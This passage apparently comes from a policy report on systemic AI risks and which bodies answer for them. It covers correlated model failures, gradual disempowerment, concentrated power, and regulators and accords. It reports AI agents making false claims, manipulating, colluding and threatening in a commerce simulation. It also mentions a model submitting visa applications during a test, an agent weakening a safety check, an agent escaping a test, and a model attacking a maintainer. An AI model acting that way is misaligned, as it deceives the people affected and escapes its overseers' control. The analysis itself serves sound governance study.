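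In both studies, the agents in a team worked for the same owner. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes simulated trade between agents with separate owners. About 13% of their e-mails contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats, although nobody had designed the prompts to elicit such messages. Evidence about interacting agents is still patchy, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for more research.

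### Who would answer for the agents?

The company that ran the team of agents is fairly clearly responsible for the sepsis program, because it could have tested the finished program and put one agent in charge of safety. A program that decides who gets treated would usually count as a medical device, so a regulator would ask how many cases it misses, regardless of how many agents wrote it.

If the hospitals' ordering agents together caused a shortage, the supplier would notice first, but it sees only orders, not the reasons behind them. Measuring the problem would require records from all ten hospitals. A health regulator could probably demand those records and tell a hospital to change its agent, but it would struggle to say which hospital had done anything wrong. No hospital is responsible for the shortage, since each answers to its own patients. Hammond and colleagues list liability for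 this kind of harm as an open problem.

### When many services share a model

AI systems can fail together without interacting. Suppose ten banks each use an AI system to check payments, and each system fails on 1% of days. The systems could fail independently, or they could be copies of one system that always fail at the same time.

| On a given day | Ten independent systems | Ten copies of one system |
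|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that two or more fail | 0.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 0.01^10 = 1 in 10^20 | 1% |

A supervisor who inspected one bank would find a 1% failure rate in either case. With the copies, there are fewer days when any bank has trouble, but on three or four days a year no bank can check payments, and customers can't avoid the problem by using a different bank.

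If only a tenth of each system's failures came from a component shared by all ten, they would all fail together on one day in 1,000, or about once every three years. If the systems were fully independent, they would effectively never all fail on the same day.

Real AI models make the same mistakes more often than independent systems would, but less often than copies would. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

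Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, and more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A bank that buys a second model as a backup may therefore get less protection than it expects, and perhaps less each year as models improve.

Part of this agreement may come from the questions. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, warns that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline, because hard questions make even unrelated models fail together. Kim and colleagues avoid some of this problem by counting only questions that both models got wrong, but a wrong option can also be unusually tempting. If 75% of wrong answers went to one option and the rest were split evenly between the other two, unrelated models would match this often:

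0.75² + 2 × 0.125² ≈ 59%

Whether models share a flaw or all failed on the same misleading input matters for working out why they fail together. It matters much less to the person using them, who gets the same wrong answer everywhere in either case.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each of 20 firms used a language model chosen at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm. If the firms had ranked people at random, that share would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. If they had all used the same model, it would have been 75%.

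Random ranking is a generous comparison, since an applicant who can't do the job should do badly everywhere. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg have also argued that shared models can help applicants on average, because those who get offers have more firms to choose from, while about as many people find work. The harm falls on applicants whom the shared model underrates, who may get 20 separate refusals, each lawful, with no firm responsible for the total.

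A single firm has little reason to choose a worse model for the sake of variety. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts that Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that sharing a scoring system can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off.

### Financial regulators take up part of the problem

Finance comes closest to having someone responsible for shared failures. Since the 2008 crisis, central banks have had staff whose job is to look for problems that spread between firms, and some of these staff now look for such problems with AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, warned that shared technologies and providers were deepening the connections between financial firms. It also said recent incidents had illustrated how hard "multi-agent dynamics" are to control. According to Business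 Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee considered what could happen to markets when many agents react to similar information.

Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank was working with foreign counterparts on simulations of when trading agents might "herd", meaning that they all buy or sell at once and make a crisis worse. Breeden added that the Bank was also working with the AI Security Institute on risks from frontier AI agents.

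Britain also has a legal power that suits such failures well. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party, which lets financial regulators oversee the services it provides to banks and other firms. By April 2026, more than a year after the regime began, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. A parliamentary committee wanted it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, and a minister expected the first decisions in 2026, as Bruce (2026) reported for Reuters.

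The regime aims to manage the failure or disruption of a supplier's services. That plainly includes a model that stops working, but less clearly includes one that keeps running and approves the same fraudulent payments at every bank. The regime also covers only finance, so it would not help the applicants whom 20 firms turned down.

International bodies still work mainly through individual firms. The Financial Stability Board (2026), which the G20 countries created after the 2008 crisis, proposed 12 sound practices for adopting AI and addressed them to financial institutions' boards and senior managers. Ten boards could each follow such advice carefully and all choose the same supplier. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, seems well aware of this risk. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that in August he urged firms and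 technology providers to prepare for simultaneous disruption through "shared technology dependencies".

For a bank's payment system, the answers to the four questions are quite good. Customers would notice a failure within minutes, and the Bank of England could find out how many firms it affected. Regulators could order the banks to make changes, and could deal with the supplier once it had been designated. Each bank answers to its customers, and the Bank of England and ministers answer to Parliament for the system. Most other sectors have no body that watches for shared failures.

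### Losing influence without a takeover

A payment failure is an event, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that might include no event that people would recognize as the moment they lost control.

Economies, cultures and governments give people much of what they want, although nothing guarantees this. They do so partly because people act deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. A company needs workers, and customers who earn enough to buy its products. In the United States, pay for work has been about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%.

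If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions stop needing people to do it. Deliberate methods such as strikes also weaken, since a strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' jobs. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, such as addictive products, and AI systems might pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do.

Losses in one area can cause losses in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, which makes it harder for voters to protect jobs. If the economy, culture and government drift away from people's interests together, Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose the ability to direct resources, and eventually even the means to feed themselves.

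Every AI system in this scenario may do exactly what its owner asked. The early stages may look like success. People could be richer than ever, with less crime and better public services, while having less and less say over any of it.

### Would people really let this happen?

Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as a historical parallel. The governments of these states live largely on income such as oil revenue, so they depend less on their citizens. With little need for taxes, they can keep the loyalty of important groups by handing out money. But political scientists disagree about how much oil is to blame for undemocratic government, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Even an oil state needs people to run its offices and police its streets, so the parallel can't show what would happen in a state that didn't need them.

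Pensioners are a more everyday problem for the theory. They do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Voting might protect everyone in the same way. *Gradual Disempowerment* answers that votes could lose their effect if AI systems came to draft, interpret and carry out the laws. That is possible, but voters would have to tolerate a lot, and they would still be able to vote while it was happening.

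People might also notice the trend and stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and countries that insist on human decisions would face the same competitive pressure as AI developers that slow down alone. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) similarly argues that government institutions come to treat human judgement as a costly bottleneck and cut it. A national law can remove this pressure between companies by binding all of them, much as laws against child labour did, but the pressure between countries is much harder to remove.

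Another reply is that one institution can correct another. If workers lose their wages, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would deal with poverty, but citizens would depend on the state for money when it no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The payments could still be a good policy, but they rely on the government staying responsive to citizens.

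*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This criticism seems fair, because unemployed people buy less and angry voters can block data centres, so the early stages of such a scenario might slow the later ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system with a goal of human welfare could find it rational to erode human control, even without competition between systems. If so, a developer could in principle look for the danger in one model, which would make it easier to assign responsibility for the risk.

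Direct evidence is limited. In the simple simulated worlds of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an AI assistant that helped one person left a bystander less able to act in 27% to 96% of settings, depending partly on the assistant's goal. This shows that helping one person can reduce another's control, but it provides very little evidence about whether entire societies would lose control.

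### Power in fewer human hands

Power that most people lose could also go to a few other people rather than to AI systems. Governments rule partly through soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Suppose a president who has lost an election orders the army to close parliament, and the plan needs 100 officers to cooperate. If each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is:

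0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

If AI systems did most of the work and the plan needed only five officers, the chance would be:

0.95^5 ≈ 77%

Real officers watch what their colleagues do, and a single refusal may not stop a coup, so the numbers overstate the contrast. But needing fewer people still makes an unlawful order easier to carry out. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could help a government predict protests and shut them down before they have any effect.

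AI systems could refuse orders too. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic instructs the model not to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Copies of one model would probably all obey or all refuse, so a well-trained model could be a stronger check than an army, but a badly trained one would be no check. Much would depend on who controls the training, and a government planning a coup would presumably look for a model without such principles.

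Courts, legislatures and a free press also limit what a leader can do, and AI could help them, for example by letting journalists search government records faster. So how much AI concentrates power depends on who can use it as well as how capable it is.

### Who owns a slow loss of control?

Legislatures have the best claim to responsibility for these failures because they have a broad duty to their citizens and the power to restrict AI in government or the army. Their main limitation is a lack of information. Statistical offices publish the share of national income that goes to workers, but Kulveit and colleagues want more direct measures of the problem, such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. Relying on legislatures is also awkward because these failures could make them less responsive to citizens.

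*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that no single agent or event causes a gradual loss of control. Much of the responsibility for managing it would therefore fall to people who deal with AI's place in society and citizens' economic needs, rather than to AI developers. That probably means labour ministries and tax authorities, which were not set up to deal with AI risk.

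Election authorities are responsible for a small part of the political problem. In 2024, for instance, the US Federal Election Commission confirmed that its ban on fraudulently posing as a candidate or party applies to material made with AI. Such rules protect voters from deception during a campaign.

In the following matrix, "partial" means a body has some of the duty, information or power to deal with a failure and has taken on at least part of that task. "Little" means its work is only marginally related to the failure.

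| Body | Multi-agent risk | Shared failure | Gradual disempowerment and concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | Partial: study teams of agents and can retrain their own models | Partial: can repair their own model, but not a whole sector's dependence on it | Partial: can train models to refuse to help with a seizure of power |
| Safety institutes | Partial: study interacting agents, but cannot compel changes | Little: mostly test one model at a time | Little: the UK institute planned to model overreliance on AI |
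| Competition regulators | Partial: price collusion | Partial: can act on concentrated supply, but rival models may share errors | Little: deal with market power, not political power |
| Human rights bodies | Little: the UN human rights office has noted cumulative harms | Little: need a person whose rights someone violated | Partial: the right to take part in public affairs, mostly through advice |
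| Development agencies | Little | Partial: the World Bank warns about dependence on a few suppliers | Little: UNDP worries about people giving up their own agency |
| Financial regulators | Partial: simulate herding and can restrict firms' agents | Close to full ownership within finance, once the UK Treasury designates suppliers | Little |
| Election authorities | Little | Little | Partial: deception in campaigns, but not votes that have lost their effect |

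## Can wider mandates or coordinating bodies close the gaps?

When a risk has no owner, a government can let an existing body apply its powers more broadly, add a new duty to that body's mandate, set up a coordinator, or ask experts to pool what they know. It can also deliberately assign the same risk to several bodies. An owner needs a duty, information and power, and each of these remedies supplies only some of them.

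| Remedy | What it mainly supplies | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch an existing mandate | Power, quickly | Old definitions of harm limit it |
| Widen a mandate | A formal duty | Staff put their main job first |
| Add a coordinator | Information, and somebody to question | It cannot make its members act |
| Pool knowledge | Information | Nobody has to act on it |
| Overlap on purpose | A second chance to catch a fault | The bodies make the same mistakes |

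### Consumer law as a safety tool

The US Federal Trade Commission has had the power to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices since 1938, and in 2026 it began using that power to examine the safety of AI models. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the inquiry started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July. On October 14 the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, and that the agency plans to make executives testify.

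The marketing materials matter because deception is usually easier to prove. If a company told customers that it tested its models thoroughly and its own documents contradict that, the FTC only has to show that the claim would mislead a reasonable customer about something important.

The FTC's authority over unfair practices also covers companies that promised nothing. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before anyone is harmed. The victims don't have to be the company's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled against a company whose website let fraudsters create cheques drawn on strangers' bank accounts. The hospital patients who were hard to fit into a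 merger review might therefore count as injured consumers under this test.

The FTC has stretched this power before. Congress never gave it general responsibility for data security, but since the early 2000s it has brought dozens of cases against companies that let hackers steal customers' information. In 2015 an appeals court accepted this use of the unfairness power in a case against the Wyndham hotel chain. Three years later another court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required reasonable security without specifying what the company had to do. An order to keep models "reasonably aligned" would probably fail for the same reason, but a specific requirement, such as keeping agents off the internet during tests, would be much more likely to survive a challenge.

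Other failures are harder for the FTC to act on. If an unreleased agent weakens a safety check inside its developer's offices, any injury to consumers is indirect. If ten hospitals' ordering agents cause a shortage, no single company's practice is obviously unfair. The FTC also cannot usually fine a company for a first offence under this power, though it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order.

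Neither company answered Axios' questions when news of the inquiry broke in September. Anthropic later said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A company has reasons to exaggerate the burden of an investigation, but few other outside bodies interested in AI safety could plausibly make Anthropic redesign a model.

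### Why an added duty comes second

A legislature could avoid stretching old law by giving an agency an explicit duty to deal with AI risks. This may achieve less than hoped because, as the law professor Eric Biber explained in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), an agency with several goals will tend to neglect those that are hard to measure and that conflict with its main one. Biber drew on the same economics as Holmström and Milgrom's model of an employee with several tasks.

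The toy office that divided 100 days between testing products and looking for unfamiliar dangers gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the legislature adds a third job, and the office gives it the same weight of 0.2 as the search for unfamiliar dangers. Days are proportional to the square of the weights, so the new job gets:

100 × 0.2²/(1² + 0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 3.7 days

The formal mandate now has three parts, but the office still spends about 93 of its 100 days on testing.

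For example, a 1960 law told the US Forest Service to manage the national forests for timber, water, grazing, recreation, and wildlife and fish. Timber was the easiest of these to count, Congress set targets for it, and the agency could keep part of the money from sales. By the late 1980s, loggers were cutting more than 12 billion board feet a year from them. In 1991 a federal judge, William Dwyer, stopped most timber sales in the habitat of the northern spotted owl. He found "a deliberate and systematic refusal" to obey the laws protecting wildlife. By the end of the 1990s the harvest had fallen by about three-quarters.

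Biber's explanation fits this well, but Dwyer gave a different one. He attributed the refusal to decisions by higher authorities in the executive branch, not to the scientists and foresters. On his account, the staff were willing to do the secondary job, but their political superiors stopped them.

Biber considered giving the neglected goal to a second agency, which could lobby or overrule the first. The owl's history is discouraging here too. Protecting species was central to the US Fish and Wildlife Service's job, yet it declined to list the owl as threatened until a judge found its decision arbitrary in 1988. Both agencies belonged to the same administration, and in both cases environmental groups had to go to court to get the law enforced.

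A new duty for AI would therefore probably need its own staff and budget, as the UK institute's criminal misuse team had. Someone outside the government would probably also need to be able to sue if the agency ignored the duty.

### A council to watch the whole system

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010, after a financial crisis that the Federal Reserve had largely failed to foresee. The Treasury secretary chairs the council, which brings together the Fed, the other federal financial regulators and an independent insurance expert. Its job is to find risks to the financial system as a whole, including those that no single member oversees.

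The council can recommend that a regulator adopt a rule. The regulator must then adopt it or something similar, or explain in writing why not. This makes neglect more embarrassing, because people know which body to blame.

At least once, the threat of such a recommendation seems to have led a regulator to return to a problem it had set aside. Investors had rushed to withdraw their money from money market funds in 2008, but in August 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) dropped a plan to make the funds safer because most of its commissioners opposed it. The council proposed its own recommendations that November, and the SEC adopted new rules in 2014. The new rules were not enough to prevent another run on some of these funds in March 2020, when the Fed had to step in.

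The council's strongest power is to place a nonbank financial company under the Fed's supervision. In 2013 and 2014 it designated the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife for this supervision, along with GE Capital, General Electric's lending arm. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a judge cancelled its designation, partly because the council had not considered what supervision would cost the company. The council released GE Capital the same year, AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left no company designated.

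GE Capital's release was arguably a success, because General Electric had reduced the danger by selling most of the business, partly to escape supervision. The other reversals had more to do with courts and elections. In 2019, under President Trump, the council made it harder to designate a company. It reversed that change in 2023 under President Biden, and in December 2025 Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he wanted the council to pay more attention to economic growth and to rules that impose undue burdens. A coordinator whose chair changes with each president will have difficulty tracking a risk that takes ten years to build.

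### London's central team and Washington's task force

In 2023 the UK government chose to leave AI to existing regulators, and promised to do some work centrally so that risks did not fall between them. In February 2024 it described a team in its science and technology department that would monitor risks across the economy and look for gaps, and it asked regulators to publish their plans for AI. Such a team should spot problems like a model update that makes agents hide their mistakes at both banks and clinics. But the team can only advise ministers, not direct regulators, and a regulator that ignores a warning does not have to explain why, whereas the SEC would have had to.

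The American coordinator is much closer to power. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, as one of its leaders and Bessent, who chairs the financial council, as a member.

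The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on October 15, 2026, which started a 120-day period that ends on February 12, 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". Misalignment fits under the third area, but none of the three obviously covers concentrated power or a gradual loss of human influence.

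Trump charged the task force with keeping America in the lead while protecting and improving Americans' lives. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that Clayton described its job as assessing risks and opportunities without allowing overregulation that stifles innovation. This mandate has several goals, and by Biber's argument, safety would come second to winning a race against China.

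The Super Intelligence Force's first case involved an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test, and its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and vice chair of the force, is to build a system for AI companies to report breaches and other incidents. This could give the government information it lacks. But Michael belongs to the camp that worries about slowing development, according to Curi (2026) in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, and participants at the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

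Scott Kupor, another of the task force's leaders, told Curi that it might eventually recommend dividing AI regulation among federal agencies. Assigning each kind of failure to one agency would settle who should act, which Diekmann's volunteers cannot do without coordinating. Dividing the work by industry, however, could recreate the gap between the banks and the clinics.

The government already reviews new models through a voluntary process in the Commerce Department. In September, a coalition asked Trump to publish the framework behind that process (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the framework, outsiders can't tell which risks the reviewers leave out.

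### The White House Accord

On September 29, five days before he announced the task force, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives their reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

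On December 3, the task force and the companies agreed on a schedule. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

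The Accord handles three of the four questions about ownership fairly well. The internal team should notice a fault, the auditor can measure it and the board can order a change. The Accord is weaker on the fourth question, who answers for a failure. Kupor and other officials think that audits and reports to boards will have serious consequences under securities law, because a board that knows about a danger cannot safely hide it from investors. However, securities law protects investors, and the maintainer whom Mythos 5 attacked was not an investor.

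Auditors whom a company chooses and pays also have a reason to please it. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy at industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Rechecking an AI audit would be harder, because alignment is harder to measure than pollution. The six companies could still pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors, though nothing in the published commitments requires them to.

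### Reports from scientists

Two international groups collect evidence on AI without any power to act on it. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at a summit in Britain in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs the group that writes it. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American opposition.

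Bengio's group covers only general-purpose AI, so the Dutch welfare-fraud system and Telangana's record-matching algorithm would fall outside its scope. Its first full report, in January 2025, had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and concentrated markets. The February 2026 edition focused on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and no longer gave those subjects their own sections. It kept cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, loss of control and effects on jobs, and added a section on human autonomy.

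The UN panel's broader remit includes AI's opportunities and social effects, but the General Assembly limited it to non-military uses. This limit has little scientific justification, since the same model can plan deliveries for a shop or an army, but governments have an obvious interest in keeping outsiders away from their weapons.

Neither group recommends policies. This helps governments that disagree about regulation accept the same description of the evidence. The climate panel on which the UN modelled its approach has followed a similar rule for decades. That panel's first report, in 1990, helped bring about a climate treaty two years later, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half.

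Even so, shared reports can help with the part of the regulatory commons problem that comes from scattered information. They can also make harm easier to foresee, which strengthens the duties that OHCHR describes. They have more trouble keeping up with events. The 2026 edition came out months before the public learned of that summer's break-ins, and Bengio's group had already started publishing shorter updates between editions.

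### Overlap on purpose

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that officials should often leave alone two bodies that do similar work, though they usually want to merge them. Engineers build reliable machines from unreliable parts by including spares, and he thought governments could do the same. The American constitution, with its two legislative chambers, separate courts and 50 states, is full of such duplication.

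His argument depends on the parts failing independently and on how an organization combines their verdicts. Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of dangerous AI models and wrongly objects to 5% of safe ones. An organization with three such reviewers, each independent of the others, could combine their verdicts in either of two ways.

| Rule | Dangerous models that get through | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
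| One reviewer decides | 30% | 5% |
| Any one of three can stop a release | 0.3³ = 2.7% | 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% |
| Two of three must object | 22% | 0.7% |

Letting any reviewer stop a release makes sense if a mistake could kill thousands of people and cannot be undone. It would not make sense for a chatbot that recommends films, where mistakes are too minor to justify delaying 14% of safe products.

Organizations that review AI systems are unlikely to be fully independent of one another. Several safety institutes use the UK institute's testing software and hire people with similar training, so if one misses a fault, the others may well miss it too. A consumer regulator that reads complaints and internal emails would be a better second check on a safety institute than another safety institute, even if it knew much less about AI. Organizations with different mandates miss different things, which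 leaves gaps when each works alone but helps them catch each other's misses when they cover the same risk.

Adding overseers also creates risks. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, has pointed out that hiring more guards for a nuclear site adds people who could help a thief. Similarly, each organization with access to an unreleased model is another place it could be stolen from.

### The case for narrow mandates

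There are still reasons to keep mandates narrow. A competition regulator that took up AI safety would need engineers it doesn't have, and its economists would have less time to investigate cartels. An organization's performance is also easier to judge when its mandate is narrow. Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey (2005) found that US federal agencies with vaguer goals tended to perform worse, as judged largely by their own employees. This fits Biber's argument but doesn't prove that vague goals cause poor performance, because agencies with difficult jobs may end up with vague goals.

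The objection is strongest against widening every regulator's mandate a little. If the CMA, the ICO and the financial regulators all acquired a general duty to consider misalignment, Parliament would have more bodies to question but less reason to blame any one of them. The objection is much weaker against assigning one specific failure, such as an agent escaping from a test, to one body that has the staff to handle it.

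Elected leaders have also left some of the gaps deliberately. When the Accord was signed, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Kupor argued that fixed rules would rest on knowledge that soon goes out of date. The White House has also proposed legislation that would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If the legislation overrode California's rules on internal deployment, it would remove one of the few duties developers have before they release a model.

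A coordinator that reports to the president cannot correct a choice the president has made, and arguably shouldn't. But voters can reasonably expect somebody to admit to the choice. When Peter Kyle ended the UK institute's work on bias, critics knew whom to blame and he had to defend himself in Parliament. No minister has announced that nobody will watch for the harm AI agents can cause by interacting badly, even when each behaves well on its own.
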